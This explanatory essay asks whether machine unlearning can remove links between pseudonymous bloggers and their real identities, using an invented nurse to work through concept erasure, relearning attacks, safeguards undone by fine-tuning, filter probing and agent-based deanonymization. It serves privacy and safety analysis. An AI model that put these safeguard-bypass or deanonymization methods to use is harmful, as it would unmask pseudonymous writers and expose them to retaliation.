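Sparse autoencoders might help find what a model has stored about a writer. Yamashita and colleagues used them to make models forget named people, but their method uses the model's activity at the person's name, and an unsigned complaint contains no name. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes whole texts by their sparse-autoencoder features, but to analyse large collections rather than to identify authors.

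The closest idea is a 2025 proposal by the writer Gwern, in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*. Gwern suggests running a model on one author's texts about many topics and keeping only the features that stay the same. These features would be the author's "persona". Forcing them to stay active should make the model write like that author, and someone could then ask the persona where it is from or how old it is. To measure how much the general ability to tell writers apart helps a model, Gwern suggests making the model treat one person's text as another's and checking how much worse its predictions become.

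This proposal includes no experiment, and it covers finding a profile but not removing one. A developer could try to train the model so that Varga's texts no longer activate her persona's features, but two problems seem likely. First, the features that stay constant across her posts would include dialysis and hospital life as well as style, so suppressing them could damage the model's knowledge of nursing. Second, if she has several styles, the proposed procedure would discard a feature that appears only in her formal complaints, because it would not be constant.

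### Giving two authors the same average

Researchers have a precise method for a narrower problem, which is hiding a label from anyone who reads a model's internal vectors. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, study linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. They prove that a label is hidden from all such classifiers exactly when every class has the same average vector:

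E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

Here X is the vector for a text and Z is its label, such as its author. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) meets this condition while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original vector. With only two authors, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors has an inverse, this simplifies to

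r(x) = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the two authors' average vectors.

Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers, for sentence length and formality, where 0 is average. Varga and Marta Lindqvist, the other invented nurse, have each written two texts.

| Text | Before (length, formality) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Varga's complaint | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
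| Varga's blog post | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Lindqvist's first letter | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Lindqvist's second letter | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the change, only sentence length separates the authors. Their averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference d is (2, 0). LEACE therefore removes sentence length and leaves formality unchanged, which makes both averages (0, 0).

Any linear score now has the same average for both authors. Developers normally train classifiers with a convex loss, a penalty that grows at least linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. Under this loss, spreading scores out around a fixed average can never lower the average penalty, so the classifier does best by giving every text the same score. In this example, giving every text even odds results in an average log loss of 0.69, while using formality as the score raises it to 0.91.

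A nonlinear classifier can separate the two writers' texts perfectly by squaring the formality number, which gives 4 for both of Varga's texts and 0 for both of Lindqvist's. A linear rule with a threshold chosen by hand can get three of the four right by attributing every text with a formality above 1 to Varga and the rest to Lindqvist. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only classifiers trained with a convex loss.

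The example works because Varga's two styles lie on either side of Lindqvist's single style. Most of the authors Yadav and colleagues studied had more than one style, so real authors could easily have equal averages and still be distinguishable.

LEACE does little damage when the label is narrow. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a small model's vectors for short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Removing more basic information did more damage. When they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of the 30-billion-weight LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. One writer's identity is far narrower than parts of speech, but the general ability to tell writers apart may not be.

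LEACE also changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Anyone with the weights could run the model without LEACE, so it would not meet the extraction standard by itself.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a label from every nonlinear classifier without doing other damage, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. More recent methods try to come close to this goal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a label became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions of the vectors. Keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information.

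In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each vector into a form that is statistically independent of the label, and a second to rebuild the original vector from the compressed form plus the label. If both succeed perfectly, the compressed form keeps everything in the vector except information about the label. But the proof assumes that the label is independent of everything worth keeping. They note that when the two are entangled, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both be achieved. Varga's identity and subject matter are entangled in this way, because she writes about dialysis as a result of working on a dialysis ward.

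### When the subject gives the author away

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that subject matter can undo an erasure. The paper covers images, but the mathematics also applies to text.

The simpler way is that the subject itself points to the author. Suppose 80% of Varga's texts are about dialysis, compared with 20% of other nurses' texts. He and colleagues measure how well someone could pick out the right text from a pair, with a tie counting as half. For someone who looks only at the subject, the best possible result is

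1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the two shares. Here β is 0.6, so the subject alone picks out Varga's text 80% of the time. Erasing her style would not change that.

Style can also remain detectable among texts on the same subject, even after LEACE has made the overall averages equal. The table shows invented average scores on one measure of style after this erasure.

| Author | Dialysis texts | Other texts | All texts |
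|---|---|---|---|
| Varga (80% dialysis) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Other nurses (20% dialysis) | −3 | 2 | 1 |

The overall averages match, so a check on all the texts together would find no difference. But within each subject, Varga scores 3 points higher than the other nurses. Someone who sorted the texts by subject first could again tell Varga's from the others'.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods when the label and the subject are associated. No erasure can make the averages equal both overall and within each subject unless it also removes the linear information about the subject. They found the same pattern with 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos. After LEACE, all four image models still contained information about the erased attribute within each group. In chest X-rays, an attack on all the images together did worse than guessing from the diagnosis,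 but it was still possible to detect who had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their alternative equalises the averages within each group without changing the groups. For Varga, this would hide how she writes about dialysis but not how often.

In the nearest test on text, *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about documents' source or language from their vectors, and separate clusters for different languages merged into one. The method worked best when the label matched a main direction of variation in the vectors. Language often does, but the identity of one nurse among millions of writers is unlikely to.

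### Unlearning a literary style

Another option is to change the model's weights. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tried this on literary style in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They were interested in EU copyright law, under which a text can infringe by being too similar in its expression, even if it copies no sentences. They translated works by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 into modern Dutch and English, and turned them into about 500 requests for a scene, each with a passage from the original as the answer. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with 1 billion weights on these in each language, then used NPO to make it unlearn about 130 of them. For some authors, they removed every work.

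Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored how closely the outputs matched the original passages on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, the scores for writing style and narrative voice were close to 1.0. After unlearning with NPO, they fell to about 0.25–0.35 on the passages the model was meant to forget, and exact copies disappeared. On the passages it was meant to keep, they were still about 0.83–0.86. NPO therefore affected style and voice as well as word-for-word recall, and most of the change was confined to the intended works.

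Some outputs still counted as very similar or near-identical on individual measures, mostly the ones for characters and the fictional world. This may be partly because the prompts mentioned characters, places and events from the originals, which a model could reuse without having memorized the originals.

The prompts also make it hard to tell how close unlearning brought the model to its original state. Before any fine-tuning, the model's average style score was 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch, but those scores came from more abstract prompts. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that the unlearned models were not equivalent to the originals, but the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones. The scores suggest that some of the style remained, but they don't show how much.

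Varga thinks the larger problem is that the experiment tests imitation but not recognition. It shows that a model can become worse at writing like an author, but the researchers did not give it an unsigned passage and ask who wrote it. A model may lose the ability to produce a style on request and still be able to name the author from the style, just as it can answer a question in one direction and fail in the other. The model also learned these styles in fine-tuning, so it may have learned them less deeply than a profile from pretraining.

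### Artists' styles in image generators

The longest-studied parallel is the removal of artists' styles from image generators. Artists have objected to programs that can paint in their style on request, and researchers have developed many ways to erase a style from a trained generator. After such an erasure, asking for a picture in the style of Van Gogh no longer produces one, but it has often still been possible to get the style in other ways.

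*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests this by giving erased models part of an image. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. In one test, the original model did the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model did the rest. Van Gogh's style came back with at least one erasure method. A method that resisted cleverly worded requests could still fail when the model was given a partial picture.

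It is not clear where the style came from in such cases. Even after five steps, the unfinished image may contain enough of Van Gogh's style for a model with general painting ability to continue it. The erased model might then be copying the style from that image rather than using anything it had retained. The same uncertainty applies when a prompt includes a writing sample.

### One signed sample

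Suppose a developer removes only the name, so the model can still tell when two texts come from the same writer. A colleague could paste in an email that Varga signed and the unsigned complaint, then ask whether the same person wrote both. A correct answer would identify Varga as the complaint's author. Removing the name would therefore protect her only from people who have nothing she signed, which probably excludes her colleagues.

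Models can do this kind of matching without any training on authorship. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, have a model rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then show it one known text by a candidate author, in both its neutral and original versions, and measure how probable the unsigned text's original wording is, given its neutral version. If the known text has the same style, it should make that wording easier to predict. The score for a candidate *a* is

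score(a) = mean over known texts t_a of log P(t | N(t); t_a, N(t_a))

where *t* is the unsigned text and N(·) is the neutral version of a text. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, the highest-scoring candidate was the right author for 71%, 70% and 89% of texts in three collections of fiction. Accuracy on fiction rose with model size, so current frontier models may do much better.

On corporate emails, the same model was right only 21% of the time, and larger models were no better than smaller ones. That collection was noisy and emails are short, but emails are also what a colleague would most likely have. Each prompt contained only one known text, but each candidate's score was an average over all their known texts, so accuracy with a single signed email could be even lower. People also write differently in different settings, so an email about shift swaps may be a poor guide to how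 Varga writes a formal complaint.

The colleague also needs a sample from the right person. If the colleague has no suspect and checks all 40 nurses at the hospital, even a test with a false-positive rate of only 5% would wrongly match about two of them. One signed sample is therefore most dangerous when someone already suspects Varga and wants confirmation.

A correct match does not show that the removal failed, because the model may just be comparing the two texts in the prompt, which a model retrained without the blog could also do. If so, the developer has met the retraining standard, but Varga has still lost her anonymity. Preventing this would require removing the model's general ability to compare writing styles, and even then the colleague could use another model.

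To test whether the profile is still there, the colleague could instead paste in only the signed email and ask what else its author has published. A model with no profile of Varga would have nothing to match the email to, while one that has kept the profile might recognise the author of a certain blog about dialysis. Removing the profile should prevent this, but removing only the name does not, because the prompt supplies the name that the developer took away.

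The tester can also check for a surviving profile by repeating the matching test with writers who were not in the training data. If the model matches Varga's texts more accurately than theirs, and both sets of texts are equally distinctive, it is probably still using something it learned about her.

No published experiment appears to have removed the link between a writing style and a name from a language model and then tested whether the model could still name the author, although a limited search could have missed one. Researchers could now run this experiment on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has public weights and correctly attributed about 5% of Reddit comments (some 67) in tests by Desai and colleagues. They could try to remove the profiles of some of those users and keep the rest for comparison. The test would need comments outside the forget set, from several forums and years, with and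 without a signed sample. It would also need versions reworded to hide the style, to check whether the model could still name the author from subject matter alone.

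## Whether a removed link can be rebuilt

If researchers ran that experiment and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash no longer named any of the chosen Reddit users, anyone could still download its weights and train them further, which might bring the names back. A link can also return without any change to the weights, because a user can put enough clues in the prompt for the model to infer who someone is, and a model with web access can search for the answer.

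### Further training

Relearning is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training. The simplest test retrains the model on the forget set and measures how much comes back. *BLADE* (2026) ran this test on TOFU's invented authors and found that forgetting weakened for both of the unlearning methods it compared. But the retraining text contains the answers, so the test may simply reteach them, as Feng and colleagues warned.

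In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) checked whether removed facts were still in a model's weights. They split the facts into two groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. They chose facts that give almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If retraining on some of them brings back the rest, the weights must have held the rest all along.

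The test rests on a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, the information is gone only when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells an observer about another. In Varga's case, the changed weights would have to look the same, apart from chance, as they would if saltmarsh9 had been Marta Lindqvist.

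Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy. Even when one method, RMU, was set harshly enough to cut accuracy to 25% on knowledge the model was supposed to keep, the model still answered many questions about the removed facts after retraining.

The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught the model random birth years for invented people, removed them, and then retrained it on some of them. With two of the three removal methods, less than 35% of the original accuracy returned. Much of that was probably guessing, because a model that had never learned any of the birth years reached 31% after the same retraining. This was only one dataset, but it supports the worry that a method tested successfully on invented bloggers could fail for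 a real one.

The design suits stated links because the pairing of names with pseudonyms is nearly arbitrary. Learning who writes one blog doesn't help a model work out who writes another, unless the two bloggers mention each other. A tester could therefore remove the links for several hundred people, retrain the model on some of them and see whether the others return. The test also resembles a realistic threat, in which someone already knows a few bloggers' names and wants to find Varga's.

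Links between writing styles and people are harder to test by retraining. Retraining on texts labeled with their authors' names might improve the model's general skill at attribution, and Deeb and Roger say their method does not cover capabilities. A tester would again need a comparison group of authors who were not in the training data. If retraining helps the model name the supposedly forgotten authors but not the comparison group, the weights still hold some information about the forgotten authors.

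Even a model that never had a composed link may start to make it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) addresses this problem in a simpler kind of model, which represents the items in a database of facts as vectors. A version retrained without the deleted facts recovered some of them from the facts that remained, so the paper counts only the rise beyond what this reference model shows. For example, further training might raise the chance that an unlearned model names Varga from 10% to 50%, and the chance for a model trained without the link from 10% to 30%. Then 20 points of the unlearned model's 40-point rise suggest that the unlearning left something behind, and the other 20 come from clues that nobody deleted.

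### Why removed facts come back, and when they do not

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the weakness to the part of a model's internal activity that unlearning changes. This activity varies much more along some directions than others, and the dominant directions are common to many texts. Unlearning mostly shifts the activity along these directions. Retraining on a few of the facts can then shift it back for all of them. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining undoes along one direction is about

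1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining undoes 90% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore removed the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, a technique they call minor component unlearning (MCU). They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Deeb and Roger's test of the dates of 20th-century events. The last column gives the model's score on a general knowledge exam.

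| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. With plain RMU, about nine-tenths of the accuracy above that level returned. With the best combination, which starts from a method that pushes the MLPs' outputs away from their original values, about a seventh returned. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU added a few points on these facts.

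*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also reports that one version of NPO stayed close to a model trained only on the retain set throughout relearning. In an example from *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), retraining brought back a woman's birth date after unlearning with three older methods, but not after unlearning with the paper's own method. So the 2024 finding that unlearning mostly hides what a model learned in pretraining no longer holds for every method. It is still the safe assumption for a method that hasn't been tested by retraining.

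Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss information if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts.

A model can relearn a removed link without anyone intending harm, but someone must have access to its weights or to a service that fine-tunes it for customers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, in this case dangerous biology. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Similarly, a hospital that adapted an open model to its paperwork might accidentally restore the link to Varga's name.

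### Inference from what the model is shown

Most people who want to identify a blogger will not retrain a model, but anyone can paste text into a prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this defeats even perfect unlearning. In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts of a cat, of being big and of being striped, and it needs the last two to recognise a zebra. A user who explains that a certain animal is a big striped cat can then discuss tigers with it. The argument runs as follows:

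1. A removed piece of knowledge follows from simpler pieces.
2. The developer has to leave the simpler pieces in place, because permitted uses depend on them.
3. The model can learn from its prompt.
4. A user can supply whatever is missing.

A model that never learned the forbidden knowledge can therefore still behave as if it had. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

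They limit the argument to content that a developer wants no one to obtain, such as instructions for making weapons, and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. The argument applies only partly to identity links. If the forum post was the model's only source for the link, a user would have to supply Varga's name to rebuild it, and a user who can do that doesn't need the model. The fourth premise still holds in that case, but no harm follows from it.

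The argument is much stronger for a composed link. A reader of the blog can paste in the posts about dialysis, bees and the broken wrist, which every other reader also has. If the model has learned about Varga from the newspaper and the newsletter, it may be able to complete the match. The second premise is weaker here, because hardly any questions depend on knowing that a particular nurse keeps bees, compared with the millions that depend on knowing what stripes are. A developer could delete the fact about the nurse with little loss, if anyone thought to ask for it.

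*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* makes a related argument using a hypothetical person, p₀. A developer retrains the model without any of p₀'s data but keeps data about people who resemble p₀. A user then enters p₀'s address and demographic details, perhaps from public sources, and asks about p₀'s health. The model combines these details with patterns it learned from the similar people and produces a sensitive and possibly correct answer about p₀.

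This works for health because similar people tend to have similar illnesses. But similar people don't share a name, so a model cannot derive the fortieth nurse's name from the other 39, however much it has learned about them. To rebuild an identity link, the model needs information about Varga herself, either in its weights or in the prompt. The example does describe a later danger, which is that a user who has already identified Varga could ask the model to guess things about her that she never wrote.

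The paper's point about drawing boundaries applies more directly to Varga. Its example is a request to delete someone's pictures, where it is unclear whether to include family photos or photos with the person in the background. The newspaper's race report is similar because it may list Varga among hundreds of runners. A narrow deletion would miss the report, while a broad one would also remove the other runners' results.

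The same paper also gives an argument for removal: people who request deletion may object to a developer using their data without consent. Deletion can then settle the complaint even if the model can still draw inferences, provided that the remaining data and the prompt were processed with proper consent. Deeb and Roger add that jailbreaks can overcome refusals, so removing knowledge from the weights offers a stronger assurance than having the model refuse to share it.

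O'Brien and colleagues reply that when a search tool can supply the missing information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. They also see an advantage in a model that lacks sensitive knowledge but can use it when shown. A company could give only trusted users a database of that knowledge.

The claim that the model adds little is plausible for a weapon recipe, but less so for identifying a blogger. A search finds a page with the recipe on it, but no single page identifies saltmarsh9. Finding out who saltmarsh9 is means reading ten years of posts and checking them against everyone they might describe, and the amount of work involved used to protect people like Varga.

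### Search and matching by an agent

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can identify the people behind online accounts. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself) then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

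In a second experiment, the system had no web access and had to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Models summarised the accounts, a similarity search narrowed the candidates to 100, and stronger models chose the best match or abstained. An employer who knows Varga's name and wants to find her blog faces a similar task. Recall is the share of people matched correctly, and precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct.

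| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts a well-known attack that matched anonymous film ratings to public ones. With only 1,000 candidates, the new system's recall at 90% precision was 68%. Recall also depended heavily on how much people wrote. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people with one film in common between the forums and 48% for those with ten or more. Ten years of posts about one hospital would give a system many more details to match.

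These rates probably overstate the risk to someone who is trying to hide. People who link their forum account to their employment history have little reason to be careful, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also tried the agent on 33 interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. It named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they could not be certain.

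The tables also assume that every person has a match among the candidates. If only a share π do, the precision becomes

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

where *t* is the share of matchable people whom the system matches correctly, *w* the share it matches wrongly, and *f* the share of unmatchable people for whom it proposes a match anyway. With t = 0.5 and both error rates at 0.05, precision is 91% when everyone has a match and 50% when one person in ten does.

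In another Reddit experiment, Lermen and colleagues estimate a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. That would require *f* to be about one in a million. This estimate deserves little weight, because they had only about 5,000 unmatchable accounts, and even if none of them was wrongly matched, *f* could be hundreds of times higher. That doubt would not reassure Varga much, because a manager who has read the blog knows that its author works at the hospital and has only 40 candidates to check.

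Changing a model's stored links would not prevent this kind of matching. The evidence about Varga is on the web, and a model that had never been trained on text by or about her could still read, summarise and compare it. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation alone cannot explain their results. The second experiment supports this because it supplied information about both the person and the account. They cite the improvement from more reasoning, but that is weak evidence, since longer reasoning also helps models recall people they are only slightly familiar with. Repeating the second experiment with accounts created after the model was trained would show whether stored links help at all.

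Removal would still prevent other harms. A model without the link would not name Varga when someone asks it only to summarise her unsigned complaint. It would also fail to identify her for a curious colleague who pastes in the complaint with web search switched off. The tests on peer reviews showed that a frontier model may be able to identify an author from a single text, without a list of candidates or any investigation. An agent rebuilding the link has to find and compare several pages, which costs money and leaves a record of searches that a company could monitor. Such monitoring has limits because each step resembles ordinary summarising or ranking.

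A deployed chatbot may also keep records outside its weights. Xu et al. note that information can survive in search indexes, caches and an agent's long-term memory after a developer has removed it from the model. If a colleague once told the chatbot who saltmarsh9 was, the chatbot could retrieve the name from memory in a later conversation, even if the developer had removed the link from the weights.

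### Acting before or after unlearning

Developers can also act before or during training, or when the model answers. The table gives a rough judgement of which links each measure could affect. None of the experiments described below involved identity links, so the entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Measure | Stated link | Composed link | Writing link | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
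| Filtering the training data | Yes, if the filter finds every copy | Only if someone lists the clues | Yes, if all her signed writing goes | Training a new model |
| Gradient routing | Yes, for labelled documents | Only for labelled clues | Yes, for labelled writing | Planning before training |
| Distillation after unlearning | Yes, if the unlearned model no longer gives it | Doubtful | Perhaps | Most of the computing for a new model |
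| Refusals and name filters | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it | Blocked harmless answers |

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. A list of keywords flagged documents about dangerous biology, and in one version a small classifier then checked them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented that, but no model withstood retraining and such a passage together.

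A filter could easily find pages that contain both "saltmarsh9" and "Ines Varga", but it would not flag the beekeepers' newsletter, which looks harmless and doesn't mention the blog. For the writing link, a developer could delete the blog, or keep the posts and delete only the username from each. Keeping the posts would let the model learn from her writing without linking it to the username, although clues in the posts could still lead to her real name. Filtering protects her only in models trained afterward.

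Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, also has to begin before training. Each training document normally changes weights throughout a model. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes so chosen documents affect only a chosen part of the model, which the developer can later delete. A separate part for every blogger would be impractical. A developer could instead route all pages that connect usernames with real names to a single part and delete it for everyone, but the model would also lose the links for people who use their pseudonyms openly.

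After a model has been trained, distillation can teach a new model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model trained on English and Korean until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model trained only on English. When trained further on Korean, the fine-tuned model still learned the language much faster than the English model did. A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs had no such advantage. A model can therefore behave almost exactly like one that never had the knowledge while its weights still hold much of it.

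Lee and colleagues then distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and the students were much harder to retrain. To save computing, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, towards 1, which replaces them with noise. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. Those results come from small models and tests on Korean and arithmetic. On a larger model tested with questions about hazardous knowledge, the method improved resistance to relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5%, perhaps because the researchers distilled on too little data.

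Distillation should discard a stated link that the unlearned model no longer reveals in any of its outputs. It is less certain to remove a composed link, because the student would still learn from those outputs that saltmarsh9 keeps bees and that Varga does too, and might use these facts to rebuild the link. A writing link could also survive if the unlearned model still predicts Varga's prose unusually well when it follows her username.

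Refusals and output filters are forms of suppression. Developers usually train a model to refuse, which changes its weights, whereas a filter acts only on the finished answer. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that leave the weights unchanged preserve a model's general abilities but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Filters have an advantage for identity links, because one that blocks "Ines Varga" in answers about saltmarsh9 works the same way whether the model got the name from a forum post, a set of clues or her style. It would still miss paraphrases of her name and would not stop anyone who has the weights.

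The filter also has to contain the link it hides. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a filter must be able to recognise Spider-Man to block him. To block Varga's link, the company would have to store her name next to her pseudonym, in a list that would expose everyone on it if it leaked. Even without the list, someone could ask whether each of the 40 nurses writes as saltmarsh9 and note which name the system refuses to discuss. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse the question for all 40.
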